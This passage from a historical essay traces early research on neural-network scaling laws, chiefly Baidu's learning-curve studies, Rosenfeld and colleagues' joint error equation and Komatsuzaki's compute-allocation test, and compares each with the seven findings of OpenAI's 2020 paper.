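For word models, the loss is proportional to D^(−0.066), so halving it takes 2^(1/0.066), or about 36,000, times as much data. With the exponent of 0.5 from the older theory, it would take 2^2, or 4, times as much. The team trained its word models on text from the Billion Word dataset, which has 768 million words of training text, so halving the loss of a model trained on all of it would take about 28 trillion words.

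The exponents are only loosely comparable between fields because the measures of error differ. Even for the same image networks, the exponent varied with the measure. It was 0.309 when the team counted a picture as wrong if the model's first choice of label was wrong, 0.488 when they did so only if the right label was missing from the model's top five, and 0.350 for cross-entropy loss.

The evidence for language was the strongest. The word models covered a 400-fold range of data, from 0.1% to 40% of the dataset, and the points lay close to a straight line on log-log axes. They lay so close partly because the team did extra tuning where the errors rose above the line, which began at 10% of the dataset for word models and 2% for character models. Hestness and colleagues took the rise as a sign of poor tuning, searched further, and found that larger batches and higher learning rates usually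 closed much of the gap. The extra search was reasonable, since an incomplete search can only overestimate the lowest achievable error. But equal effort on the smaller subsets might have lowered those points too, and changed the slope.

### Better architectures lower the line without tilting it

Within a field, a better architecture or training method reduced the error by about the same percentage at every dataset size, but it did not make the error fall faster as data grew. The Baidu team called this the most surprising result. If the error is a × D^(−β), these improvements reduce a but leave β unchanged, which lowers the line on log-log axes without changing its slope.

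For word models, the team compared LSTMs with two and four layers and recurrent highway networks, which also read text one step at a time but have a quite different internal structure. All improved at nearly the same rate. For character models, they compared two methods of adjusting the parameters. The better one, Adam, gave a loss about 5% lower than the other throughout, but the two methods had similar exponents, 0.095 and 0.094. In speech, two designs with different encoders and decoders had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296.

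The exponents agreed a little less closely than the team's main account suggests. The team reported word-model exponents within 1% of 0.0656, but their appendix lists 0.070 for the recurrent highway network. That difference of about 0.004 changes the predicted loss by only about 2% over the range they tested. More importantly, all the language and speech comparisons were between recurrent networks, so they provided no evidence about the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced six months earlier.

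Architecture still matters in language, where the exponent is 0.066 and an architecture that cuts the loss by 10% has the same effect as about five times as much data. In speech, where the exponent is 0.299, a 10% cut is equivalent to only 1.4 times as much data. The smaller the exponent, the more slowly added data reduces error, and the more valuable an improvement from any other source becomes.

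If two designs have parallel lines, their relative difference is the same at every scale, so a laboratory can compare them on a small dataset and train only the better one on a large dataset. Researchers at Bell Labs had warned against this because learning curves can cross. The two results are compatible, since the Bell Labs designs had fixed sizes and could run out of capacity at different points, whereas Baidu enlarged each design along with the data. Hestness and colleagues also warned that it is hard to know when a small dataset is large enough for a fair comparison, because a badly tuned model can do no better than guessing even with plenty of data.

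### The best model grows more slowly than the data

The team also recorded the size of the best model for each shard. For two-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks predicting words, the best N grew as D^0.69, so with ten times as much data, the best model was about five times as large. The exponent was 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs, 0.78 or 0.92 for character models, depending on the training method, and 0.57 for image classifiers. The team had too few model sizes in speech to give a comparable figure.

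All of these exponents are below 1, so the data has to grow faster than the model, whereas Kaplan and colleagues later found that it could grow more slowly. Part of the difference may arise because the Baidu team asked which model does best on a given dataset when nothing restrains it from memorising the examples. The answer is useful to a company with a fixed collection of recordings and as much time as it needs, but not to one deciding how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data.

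### Three regions, and what to do with them

Hestness and colleagues sketched a typical learning curve with three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it can do no better than guess. Their image classifiers stayed there until they had about 25 examples of each of the 1,000 kinds of object. In the second, the power-law region, each new example helps by a predictable amount. In the third, the curve flattens out at the irreducible error, which remains because some examples are ambiguous or mislabelled. The team had seen this last region only on toy problems, so their curves for real tasks could not show where it began.

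The Baidu researchers suggested several uses for the power-law region. An engineer whose model does worse than the power law predicts should suspect a fault in the training. A manager can estimate what a larger dataset would achieve before paying for it. Because the required model size is also predictable, a laboratory can project the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. This last use is close to what OpenAI later did, although the Baidu paper contains no equation for it.

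They also told chip designers that if error falls predictably with data and compute, each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable gain in accuracy, larger in some fields than in others. Designers could also judge techniques that give up some accuracy for speed, such as calculating with fewer digits. The team thought that training larger models on more data might easily recover a loss of accuracy of up to 20%. Their exponents support this for speech, where making up for a 20% higher error takes less than twice as much data, but a word model needs about 16 times as much.

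### Larger models in fewer steps

In 2018, three members of the team, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, followed up the question of training time in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*. Many people assumed that a larger model takes longer to train, since each step involves more arithmetic. The researchers split training time into the number of steps and the time per step. They trained character, word and speech models of different widths on several shards, with the batch size fixed, and counted the steps until each model came within 1% of its lowest loss on unseen data.

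Larger models needed fewer steps. The number was approximately

steps = a × D^j / N^k + b

where a, b, j and k depend on the task and the architecture. More data meant more steps and a larger model meant fewer, up to a size beyond which there was no further gain. Time per step grew in proportion to N. If k is close to 1, the two effects roughly cancel, and a larger model takes about as long to train as a smaller one. In their character-model example, trained on 0.01% of the Billion Word dataset, the larger models finished sooner on an existing GPU.

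This is an early version of OpenAI's finding 6, that larger models learn more from each token. With a fixed batch size, fewer steps mean fewer examples processed. Ardalani and colleagues believed they were the first to observe this effect. Their evidence was much more limited than OpenAI's. It came from a short paper on recurrent networks with at most about a hundred million parameters, and they counted steps to each model's own lowest loss rather than to a common target.

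They also found that once a model was large enough for its shard, making it even larger hardly changed the loss, as long as they stopped training at the best point. This makes the 2017 model-size result less definite than it looks. If the loss is nearly flat beyond a certain size, D^0.69 is closer to a minimum size than an ideal one, and there is little reason not to train a larger model.

Ardalani and colleagues drew that conclusion. They expected model size and compute to grow even faster than datasets, which agrees in direction with OpenAI's allocation rule in finding 7. However, they were concerned with training time and how to spread a model over many chips, and they didn't calculate the best way to split a compute budget between model size and data. They recommended that hardware designers support model parallelism, in which several chips each hold part of one model.

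### What better-than-human accuracy would cost

In the next sequel, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) collected accuracy targets from experts and earlier studies, then used the 2017 exponents to predict the data and model size each target would require. They presented it in February at PPoPP (2019), a conference on parallel programming, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

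| Task | Best error then | Target | Data | Parameters | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | × 100 | 24 billion | 84 years |
| Next character | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | × 971 | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | × 750 | 19 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% | 4% | × 33 | 0.73 billion | 93 days |
| Images | 19.4% | 5% | × 81 | 0.73 billion | 84 days |

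(Nats and bits are units of loss. The loss figures elsewhere are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The word-model row shows how the forecasts were calculated. Cutting the loss from 3.37 to 2.48 means dividing it by 1.36. That takes about 100 times as much data, or 77 billion words, because 1.36^(1/0.066) is about 100. In the 2019 paper, the best number of parameters grows as the amount of data to the power 0.68, so 100 times the data calls for about 23 times the parameters. The leading word models already had about a billion parameters, so the forecast was a model of about 24 billion, 16 times the size of the full GPT-2.

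Hestness and colleagues estimated computing time by counting arithmetic operations. For a large word model, their method gives six operations per parameter per word, as in OpenAI's C = 6ND. Their method was published nearly a year before OpenAI's paper.

The forecasts for language probably underestimated how much data would be needed. The targets for words and characters were near the estimated lower limit for English text, below which no model can go. But the team projected how much data it would take to reach them by extending a pure power law, which ignores the flattening that their own sketch showed near such a limit. If the estimates of the limit were right, the last part of the improvement would have taken far more than 100 times as much data.

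They then worked out how to train the word model in practice. Switching to a kind of LSTM that needed less computation cut the training time by a factor of about 12. A pass through the data would then take about a week on 2,048 chips running at only 14.5% of their capacity for arithmetic. Memory was the other obstacle, since the model needed about 114 gigabytes and a leading chip had 32. The team asked chip makers for much more memory per chip and larger caches. They thought that speech and image recognition were within reach of existing methods but that language would need "significant innovation".

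### What the measurements left out

Between 2017 and 2019, the Baidu researchers published the law relating loss to dataset size (finding 2), a version of finding 6 and a way of counting compute. They did not publish a law for how loss depends on model size when data is plentiful (finding 1), because they varied model size only to find the best one for each dataset. They also had no single equation predicting loss from both model size and dataset size (finding 4), and no rule for how best to allocate a compute budget (finding 7).

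They also had no compute law (finding 3), but their exponents come close to implying one. If compute C is proportional to N times D, and the best N grows as D^0.69, then C grows as D^1.69. The loss of a word model therefore falls as C^(−0.066/1.69), or C^(−0.039). Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 0.97, the same to two decimal places as in OpenAI's law. The calculation assumes the same number of passes through the data at every scale, and it describes models trained until they stop improving, which OpenAI found to be an inefficient use of compute. Still, anyone with the 2017 paper could have done it in a few minutes and got a fair idea of how far extra compute would lower the loss.

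The small scale of the experiments was a more serious gap. The largest model the team reported in 2017 had 193 million parameters, about an eighth as many as the full GPT-2, and they often ran out of GPU memory on the largest shards. Nobody could tell from these results whether the lines would stay straight for models ten or a hundred times larger, or for Transformers, which soon replaced LSTMs in most language research.

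### Who noticed

Baidu tried to attract attention to the work. The lab wrote in a blog post that it hoped to "spark a broader conversation" about speeding up progress in deep learning, and ETF Trends, a website about investment funds, republished the post. Joel Hestness (2018) presented the curves at an industry conference in San Francisco, in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, alongside the lab's research on speech recognition and generation. The lab wanted larger datasets and more computing power to make its speech products more accurate. Greg Diamos (2019) spoke on the same theme in *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters*, at a conference run by the chip maker NVIDIA.

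Jack Clark (2017), who was then working at OpenAI, described the results on Christmas Day in *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, as "rules-of-thumb" for how a model's size relates to its performance. He thought they were useful but still needed experimental validation, and took them as a further sign that compute would become as strategically important as data.

In March 2018 Adrian Colyer called the study "really wonderful" on *The Morning Paper*, his blog about computer science research, and thought it could affect company strategies. He mainly presented it as a way to quantify the advantage of having more data, and discussed model size only briefly. He originally wrote that more data puts a model on an "exponential path of improvement", but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a power law is much slower. The data-science site KDnuggets republished his summary in May. *New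 Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*, from the medical imaging software company Aidoc, drew lessons for managing deep learning projects.

The Baidu study's most important readers were at OpenAI, whose GPT-2 team cited it in February 2019 as a thorough analysis of how performance changes with model capacity and dataset size. The team added that its own results, although noisier, suggested that similar trends continued above a billion parameters. OpenAI therefore knew about Baidu's curves before it published its own scaling equations in 2020.

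Later researchers have given Baidu more credit than it is due. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, for example, jointly credits Baidu's 2017 paper and OpenAI's 2020 paper with showing that loss follows power laws in data, parameters and compute (*Evaluating the Robustness of* (2025)). The joint credit is right for data, but the laws for parameters and compute came from OpenAI.

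### Why so little happened

Baidu had scaling curves two years before OpenAI published its own. By early 2019, three Baidu researchers had also estimated what it would take to train a language model with 24 billion parameters, and they used the estimate to advise chip designers. Why didn't this work lead to a race to build larger language models?

One reason is that the results made language look like the worst field to invest in. Halving the error of word models would take thousands of times more data than halving it in speech or images, and the 2019 forecast put the improvements in speech and images within reach of existing methods. A company that sold speech recognition had good reason to start with those fields. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's exponents for language were nearly as small. By 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, which could write passable news stories and attempt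 tasks that nobody had trained it for. That gave its researchers reason to think that lowering the loss by a few percent was very valuable, which they could not have learned from a learning curve.

The audience probably mattered too. Hestness had trained as a computer architect, and the sequels mostly addressed people who design chips and parallel software, who wanted to know how much memory to put on a chip. Language modelling researchers were moving to Transformers and could reasonably doubt that measurements on LSTMs would apply to the new models.

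The 2017 paper also gave most readers little to act on. Its measurements confirmed their belief that more data helps, and they could use its rule for model size to work out how large a model their dataset required. OpenAI's allocation rule implied that they were probably training models that were too small for too long, and showed how to get a lower loss from the same compute budget. Baidu's researchers came close to this rule in 2018, when they found that larger models need fewer steps, but they treated the finding as a point about hardware.

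This history is evidence that publishing a scaling equation is not enough to change what laboratories build. It is weaker evidence that the 2020 findings would have gone unnoticed for long without OpenAI, because the people who took Baidu's curves most seriously worked there, and the counterfactual removes their work.

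## Studies of 2018 and 2019 that joined model size and data in one equation

Baidu's researchers had looked for the best model for each amount of data, so engineers could not use their curves to predict how a model that was too small or too large for its dataset would perform. Such predictions require an equation containing both N and D. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues published one in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* on 27 September 2019, about four months before OpenAI's paper reported finding 4. They also stated a condition for using compute efficiently, which is the central idea of finding 7.

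### Shrinking models and datasets together

Jonathan Rosenfeld was a graduate student at MIT who, like Kaplan, had trained in physics. He and his colleagues wanted to know how much data and how large a model they would need to reach a given error. They took standard networks and datasets, made smaller versions of both, and trained every combination.

They used six image datasets and three text datasets. The largest image dataset was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and the largest text dataset was WikiText-103, with 100 million words from Wikipedia. They halved each dataset five or six times and varied the size of each model by factors of four, which gave 42 to 49 combinations per dataset. ImageNet had 49, from seven dataset sizes and seven model sizes, with models ranging from about 6,000 to 25.5 million parameters. For WikiText-103 they used Transformer-XL,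 a variant of the Transformer, with up to 41 million parameters. They left word embeddings out of the parameter count, as OpenAI did a few months later.

In their main experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues changed only the width of the network (the number of units in each layer) and kept the number of layers, the learning rate and all other settings fixed. Baidu's team had searched for good settings at every scale, which Rosenfeld and colleagues thought took far too much computation. A prediction from small models saves little if you still have to run a search at full scale to find out what a large model can do. With fixed settings, however, a learning rate that suits one size may not suit another, so some of the measured change in error could be due to poor tuning.

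### Building the equation from its requirements

The same pattern appeared on nearly every dataset. With D fixed, the error fell roughly as a power law in N and then levelled off at a value that depended on D. The same was true with N and D swapped. Rosenfeld and colleagues required their equation to reproduce both patterns, change smoothly, and never give a higher error for a larger model or dataset. It also had to approach an irreducible error as the model and dataset grew, and the error of random guessing as they shrank.

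The simplest way to get both patterns is to add two power laws and a constant:

x = a / D^α + b / N^β + c

The constant c accounts for irreducible error. If the model is very large, the term b / N^β vanishes, leaving a power law in D that levels off at c. If the model is small, that term stays large, and more data cannot bring x below b / N^β + c. The same holds with data and model size swapped.

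But x grows without limit as the model or dataset shrinks, whereas a real classifier can do no worse than guess. On ImageNet, random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The team therefore passed x through another formula:

error = E × x / √(x² + η²)

E is the error of random guessing, and η sets the point at which the model starts to do better than that. When x is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to E. When x is much smaller than η, the error is nearly proportional to x, so it follows the power laws. The paper uses an equivalent formula with complex numbers. Rosenfeld and colleagues said they chose the fraction for convenience and did not claim that the equation was the true law.

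For ImageNet, they fitted x = 1 / D^0.75 + 0.76 / N^0.61 + 3.63 and η = 18.5, where D and N are fractions of the full dataset and the full model. At full size, x is 5.39 and the error is 28%. With an eighth of the data and a sixteenth of the model, x rises to 12.5 and the error to 56%. For the smallest model on the smallest dataset, x is about 148 and the error is 99%, which is hardly better than guessing.

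The equation has five or six adjustable numbers, depending on the task, and fitted all nine datasets well. The team held back a tenth of the measurements at a time and predicted them from the rest. The average relative error was below 1% on every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%. The equation also fitted when they varied depth instead of width on one image dataset, and when they tried three architectures and two training methods on another.

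### Predicting large runs from small ones

The team also tested whether the equation could predict beyond the measurements, which is harder than filling in gaps between them. On ImageNet, they fitted it only to models up to a sixteenth of full size, trained on up to an eighth of the data. From these 20 small runs, they predicted the error of runs with both larger models and more data. The predictions missed the true error by 4.5% of its value on average, which is a little over one percentage point when the true error is 28%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, the average miss was 0.5%.

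These averages slightly understate the method's error because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The standard deviations of the errors were 4.7% on ImageNet and 1.7% on WikiText-103. Under OpenAI's law for model size, reducing loss by 1.7% takes about 25% more parameters, so the language forecast was still accurate enough for planning.

The method also needed little compute if the compute for a run is proportional to N × D. On that assumption, the 20 small ImageNet runs together used about a fiftieth as much as the largest one. *Predicting how well neural networks will scale*, a news article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Rosenfeld worked, reports a similar saving. The method failed when the small models were still close to random guessing, as on some of the smaller image datasets, because such runs contain almost no information about how fast the error will fall later.

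The constant c is less reliable than the forecasts. Rosenfeld and colleagues described c, the irreducible error, as a property of the dataset, and their fits put it at 19% for ImageNet and at a loss of 3.20 per word for WikiText-103. Other researchers had already done better on both. Google's EfficientNet had reached an error of 15.7% on ImageNet in May 2019. On WikiText-103, GPT-2 had reached a loss of 2.86 in February 2019, beating the previous record of 2.91 from the paper that introduced Transformer-XL. The fitted limit therefore applied only to one design trained in one way, and a laboratory that treated it as final would have stopped too early.

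### The cheapest way to reach a given error

Near the end of the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how to reach a given error with the least compute. They assumed that every run passes over its data the same number of times, which makes compute proportional to N × D. They therefore had to minimise N × D while holding the error fixed. This passage is in the version revised after peer review, so it may date from the last weeks of 2019 rather than September.

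Fixing the error fixes the sum a / D^α + b / N^β, so the constant and the random-guess formula drop out. Now suppose we make the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller, which leaves the compute almost unchanged. The model term shrinks by about β% of its value, and the data term grows by about α% of its value. If the shrinkage is greater than the growth, the change lowers the error at no cost and we should keep going. If it is smaller, we should go the other way. At the best split the two are equal:

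α × a / D^α = β × b / N^β

The paper gives this condition in a slightly different arrangement and stops there, but the rule for growth takes only two more steps. For the two sides to stay equal as the budget grows, D must be proportional to N^(β/α). Compute is then proportional to N × N^(β/α), or N^((α+β)/α). Turning this around gives

N proportional to C^(α/(α+β))

D proportional to C^(β/(α+β))

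If α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, N grows as C^(2/3) and D as C^(1/3), so with 100 times the compute, the optimal model is about 21.5 times as large and is trained on 4.6 times as much data. As in OpenAI's rule, most of the new compute goes to the model, because the data term has the larger exponent. Both terms fall to 54% of their previous size.

That last figure also implies a power law in compute. If we always split the budget optimally, the part of x above the constant falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), with an exponent of 0.13 in this example. Anyone who accepted the additive equation could therefore have derived versions of findings 3 and 7 from it on paper.

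The exponents that Rosenfeld and colleagues had actually measured give quite different advice from one dataset to the next:

| Dataset | α (data) | β (model) | N grows as | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.61 | C^0.55 | 13 × model, 7.9 × data |
| Penn Treebank | 0.81 | 0.34 | C^0.70 | 26 × model, 3.9 × data |
| WikiText-2 | 1.01 | 0.22 | C^0.82 | 44 × model, 2.3 × data |
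| WikiText-103 | 0.74 | 0.56 | C^0.57 | 14 × model, 7.3 × data |

(These exponents are much larger than OpenAI's 0.095 and 0.076 mainly because they describe only the part of the error above a constant, and OpenAI's equation has no constant.)

WikiText-103 is the best guide to large language models, because it is by far the largest of the three text datasets and the only one on which the team used a Transformer. Its exponents imply considerably more data than OpenAI's rule, under which 100 times the compute means a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much data. The researchers who corrected OpenAI's rule in 2022 used an equation with the same additive form and also recommended more data. But Rosenfeld and colleagues cannot be credited with the right answer in 2019, because they did not calculate these growth rates, and someone relying on Penn Treebank would have got a result close to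 OpenAI's 0.73.

They also did not test the condition at scale, which would have meant training models of several sizes on the same large budget and checking whether the predicted size did best. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, less than a thirtieth as many as the full GPT-2.

### Five tokens per parameter

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, June 2019) had already reported a small test of how to split compute, which compared Transformers of different sizes at equal compute. Aran Komatsuzaki, of the School of Mathematics at Georgia Tech, ran the experiments on a single GPU.

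He considered it wasteful to make many passes, or epochs, over the same text, as researchers usually did. He put the usual number at between 10 and 200. Repeating text makes sense when data is scarce, but anyone can download more from the web. He trained a 45-million-parameter Transformer for ten passes over 45 million tokens, then trained an identical model for one pass over 450 million. The second model reached the first one's best loss in less than a third of the steps. Techniques that prevent memorisation only slowed the second model down, since it never saw the same sentence twice.

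Komatsuzaki then asked how large the model should be. He plotted the loss of models with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters during training and shifted the curves to show loss against compute. The smallest model was best at first, then the middle one, then the largest. From the ranges in which each was best, he concluded that a model should see about five tokens per parameter. The ranges overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, so five was a rough midpoint.

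With a fixed ratio, N and D each grow as the square root of C. His measurements support this a little better than the rough midpoint suggests. The middle model overtook the smallest after 12,000 of its own training steps, and the largest overtook the middle one at seven times that compute, equal to 84,000 of the middle model's steps. If the best size at each crossing is the geometric mean of the two models that tie there, it rose from about 28 million to 76 million parameters. That is a factor of 2.7, close to the square root of 7, which is 2.6. Two crossings can't establish a law, but they suggest an exponent near 0.5. The researchers who revised OpenAI's rule in 2022 also concluded that N and D should grow about equally.

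The curves also showed that the loss fell as a power law in the number of steps over the middle part of training. The exponent was about 0.067, almost the same as Baidu's 0.066 for word-level language models. In one-pass training, each step uses new text, so the curves also show how the loss falls with the amount of data.

GPT-2's developers had not reported how many passes they made over the training data, but Komatsuzaki estimated that the model had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter. He thought that larger datasets, fewer passes and better-chosen model sizes might cut the cost of training models like GPT-2 by as much as a factor of 10. This is close to OpenAI's advice, published seven months later, to train larger models for less time. The main weakness of his study was that its model sizes spanned only a factor of seven. He also had no equation for the loss at an arbitrary N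 and D, so his method could suggest a size for a large model but could not predict how well it would perform.

### A power law in the GPT-2 tables

OpenAI had already trained much larger models by then. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, February 2019), compared four Transformers with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. When tested on other datasets without further training, the larger models did better on almost all of them. For instance, accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage on the LAMBADA test rose with model size from 46% to 55%, 60% and 63%.

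Radford and colleagues described the improvement across tasks as "log-linear" and did not fit an equation. Yet their results for WikiText-103 come close to one. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so taking logarithms recovers the loss:

| Parameters | Perplexity | Loss | Power law through the first and last points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 37.5 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
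| 345 million | 26.4 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| 762 million | 22.1 | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.5 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The power law has an exponent of 0.092, close to the 0.076 in finding 1, and it misses the two middle points by less than 1.5%. A reader could easily have calculated it the week the paper came out, but it would have been a weak basis for a forecast. A straight line in the logarithm of N fits these four points about as well, and the same calculation on the paper's results for the Billion Word dataset gives an exponent of only 0.056.

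All four models learned from the same dataset, so comparing them doesn't show how much data a larger model needs. It does show that data was not yet the limit, because even the largest model did about equally well on its training text and on unseen text, and its loss was still falling when training ended. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, called the model "a direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data. The company expected performance on tasks such as translation and summarising to improve further with more compute and data. OpenAI had the models needed to measure a scaling law and a reason to want one, but published no equation that year.

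### How many examples to process at once

Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei had been working on a related problem before GPT-2 came out. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), they asked how large a batch can usefully be. A laboratory can split a large batch over many chips and finish training sooner, but beyond some point a larger batch only wastes compute.

They explained where that point lies. Each example suggests a direction in which to adjust the parameters, called a gradient, and the suggestions differ. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance of this noise by B. While the noise is greater than the signal, doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. Once the average is accurate, doubling it again adds little. The changeover comes at roughly

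noise scale = variance of the gradient between examples / squared length of the average gradient

The noise scale is easy to measure during a single training run. McCandlish and colleagues compared it with the largest useful batch size, which they found by training at many batch sizes. That size ranged from about 20 for a small image model to over 10 million for a system that played the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within a factor of ten.

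They also found an equation for the trade-off between time and compute:

(steps / fewest possible steps − 1) × (examples / fewest possible examples − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size, both brackets equal 1, and training takes twice the minimum number of steps and of examples. Getting within 10% of the fewest possible steps takes 11 times the minimum number of examples. Kaplan and colleagues used this equation in 2020 to correct their compute law for batch size.

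The study has no equation for loss in terms of N or D, but it compared LSTMs of three sizes and found that the noise scale depended on the loss and hardly at all on model size. The comparison also showed in passing that larger LSTMs had a lower loss after the same number of tokens, which is finding 6.

It is also good evidence of where the 2020 paper came from. McCandlish and colleagues said their broader aim was "to better understand the scaling of learning with computational and data resources", and cited Baidu's 2017 study as one that had addressed this question by varying model size. They also thanked Joel Hestness, the Baidu study's first author, for comments on a draft. So by December 2018, the people who would lead OpenAI's scaling work had taken up Baidu's question and were in touch with its team.

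### Balancing depth, width and resolution

In May 2019, *EfficientNet*, by Tan and Le at Google, addressed a different allocation problem. An engineer with more compute for an image classifier can add layers, widen them or use higher-resolution images. Most people had increased one of these at a time, and the gains soon shrank.

Tan and Le increased depth, width and resolution together. The compute needed to process an image is proportional to depth, to the square of width and to the square of resolution. They took a small network and searched for the best way to use twice the compute. The best combination was 1.2 times the depth, 1.1 times the width and 1.15 times the resolution, which multiplies the compute by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. They then applied the same three factors repeatedly, without searching again, to produce seven larger networks. The largest classified 84.3% of ImageNet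 pictures correctly with 66 million parameters, matching a previous network that had 557 million.

With about four times the compute of the smallest network, increasing only depth, only width or only resolution gave an accuracy of about 79%, while increasing all three gave 81.1%. Rosenfeld (2021) likewise argued from his image experiments, in his doctoral thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, that error depends on width and depth separately and not on the number of parameters as such. Both seem to conflict with finding 5, that the shape of a model matters little, but finding 5 is about Transformers trained on text and has exceptions for extreme shapes.

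EfficientNet used the same basic strategy as OpenAI's allocation rule, which is to find the best proportions at small scale, where the search takes less compute, and keep them at large scale. But Tan and Le kept the dataset fixed and had no equation for the error. Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed this out and reported that their own equation fitted the published EfficientNet results.

### How close these studies had come by the end of 2019

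| Study | Equation for error | Rule for using compute | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCandlish and colleagues, December 2018 | None | Largest useful batch size | No law for model size or data |
| Radford and colleagues, February 2019 | None | None | Four models, one dataset |
| Tan and Le, May 2019 | None | Proportions of an image network | Data held fixed |
| Komatsuzaki, June 2019 | Loss against training steps | Five tokens per parameter | Three models, up to 128 million parameters |
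| Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | Error from N and D | A condition, untested | Language models only up to 41 million parameters |

The remaining work was mostly to run larger experiments. A team could have extended Rosenfeld's grid to models the size of GPT-2, training them for one pass over a large web dataset as Komatsuzaki advised. That experiment would have covered much of findings 1 to 4 and 7 without a new idea, although it would have needed far more compute than Komatsuzaki's single GPU could provide.

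The researchers outside OpenAI were not obviously about to do this. Rosenfeld and colleagues cited Baidu and EfficientNet but not GPT-2, Komatsuzaki or the batch-size study, and they planned to work next on how settings such as the learning rate should change with scale. They also presented the equation for a different purpose, saving compute, and Nir Shavit, the team's senior member, stressed in MIT CSAIL's article that it would help academics, who have little compute. Komatsuzaki did write about reducing the cost of models like GPT-2. He thanked Lukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, for feedback, so at least one leading language researcher outside OpenAI probably knew of the argument by the middle of 2019.

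In his thesis, Rosenfeld wrote that OpenAI's paper followed his team's with "very similar results" for language, confirmed at a much larger scale. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that its work was complete before his paper came out. These accounts can both be true, and they make the joint equation a case of multiple discovery, since two groups with different motives and very different budgets arrived at it within months of each other. No second group had found the allocation rule, because the only experiment on it outside OpenAI had used three small models.

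## What the 2020 paper added to the earlier work

By the end of 2019, researchers had published some version of most of the seven findings in OpenAI's paper. The table lists the earliest known statement of each finding. The last two rows cover features of the study itself, its range of model sizes and the kind of model and text it used.

| Finding | Earliest known statement | Date | What changed in 2020 |
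|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power law in N | Rosenfeld and colleagues, for images and text | September 2019 | Sizes spanning a factor of two million, up from about 4,000 for language |
| 2. Power law in D | Cortes and colleagues, for digits; Hestness and colleagues, for neural language models | 1993; December 2017 | Up to 23 billion tokens, up from about 300 million words |
| 3. Power law in C | No explicit statement, though Baidu's exponents imply one | – | First explicit law |
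| 4. Joint equation | Rosenfeld and colleagues | September 2019 | Much larger language models |
| 5. Shape matters little | Hestness and colleagues, comparing two layers with four | December 2017 | Systematic tests on Transformers |
| 6. Larger models learn more from each token | Ardalani and colleagues | 2018 | Comparison at equal loss, with savings of up to almost 100 times |
| 7. Compute-optimal allocation | Komatsuzaki, from three models | June 2019 | A fitted rule over a wide range, later corrected |
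| Range of model sizes | Hestness and colleagues, up to 193 million parameters | December 2017 | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Transformers trained on web text | Radford and colleagues, four models | February 2019 | Equations fitted to many models |

The data law and the joint equation were the least original parts of the paper. The range of dataset sizes was only modestly wider than Baidu's, about 1,000-fold compared with 400-fold. OpenAI went much further than anyone else in model size, which mattered most to a laboratory that wanted to forecast how an even larger model would perform.

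There was little earlier evidence for finding 5. Baidu's word models with four layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, and its other comparisons were of the learning curve's slope. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with 2 to 207 layers and found that the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on performance. They also tried recurrent Transformers, which apply the same parameters several times. These did slightly better than ordinary Transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than those using the same compute.

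OpenAI could also check its scaling laws against each other, which is hard to do with only one or two. The team used the equation for training time and a formula for the best batch size to predict that loss would fall with compute with an exponent of 0.054. The measured exponent was 0.050. This kind of agreement is a reason to trust equations that have no theory behind them, although the team still missed errors that affected all the runs.

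Some of the paper's smaller results have no obvious predecessor. The team could roughly predict a model's final loss from the early part of its training. They also found that the loss on a token fell as a power law in the token's position in the passage, since the model has more preceding text to use when predicting later tokens.

### How OpenAI described its debts

Kaplan and colleagues discussed earlier work in a short section near the end. They described as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature" two Baidu papers, the 2017 study and the 2019 forecast of what better-than-human accuracy would take. They saw parallels between their allocation rule and Komatsuzaki's work, and noted that EfficientNet's accuracy seemed to follow an approximate power law in model size. They also pointed to power laws in two older statistical methods, density estimation and random forests, which suggest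 that an exponent may be, very roughly, one divided by the number of relevant features in the data.

The 2020 paper does not cite the 1993 Bell Labs paper, which used a power law to forecast a large training run. It also does not cite a 2018 paper by Ardalani and colleagues, which reported that larger models need fewer training steps. A reader could therefore have thought the 2020 paper's similar result, finding 6, was entirely new. Leaving out the 2018 paper was probably innocent, since it was short and mostly of interest to hardware designers.

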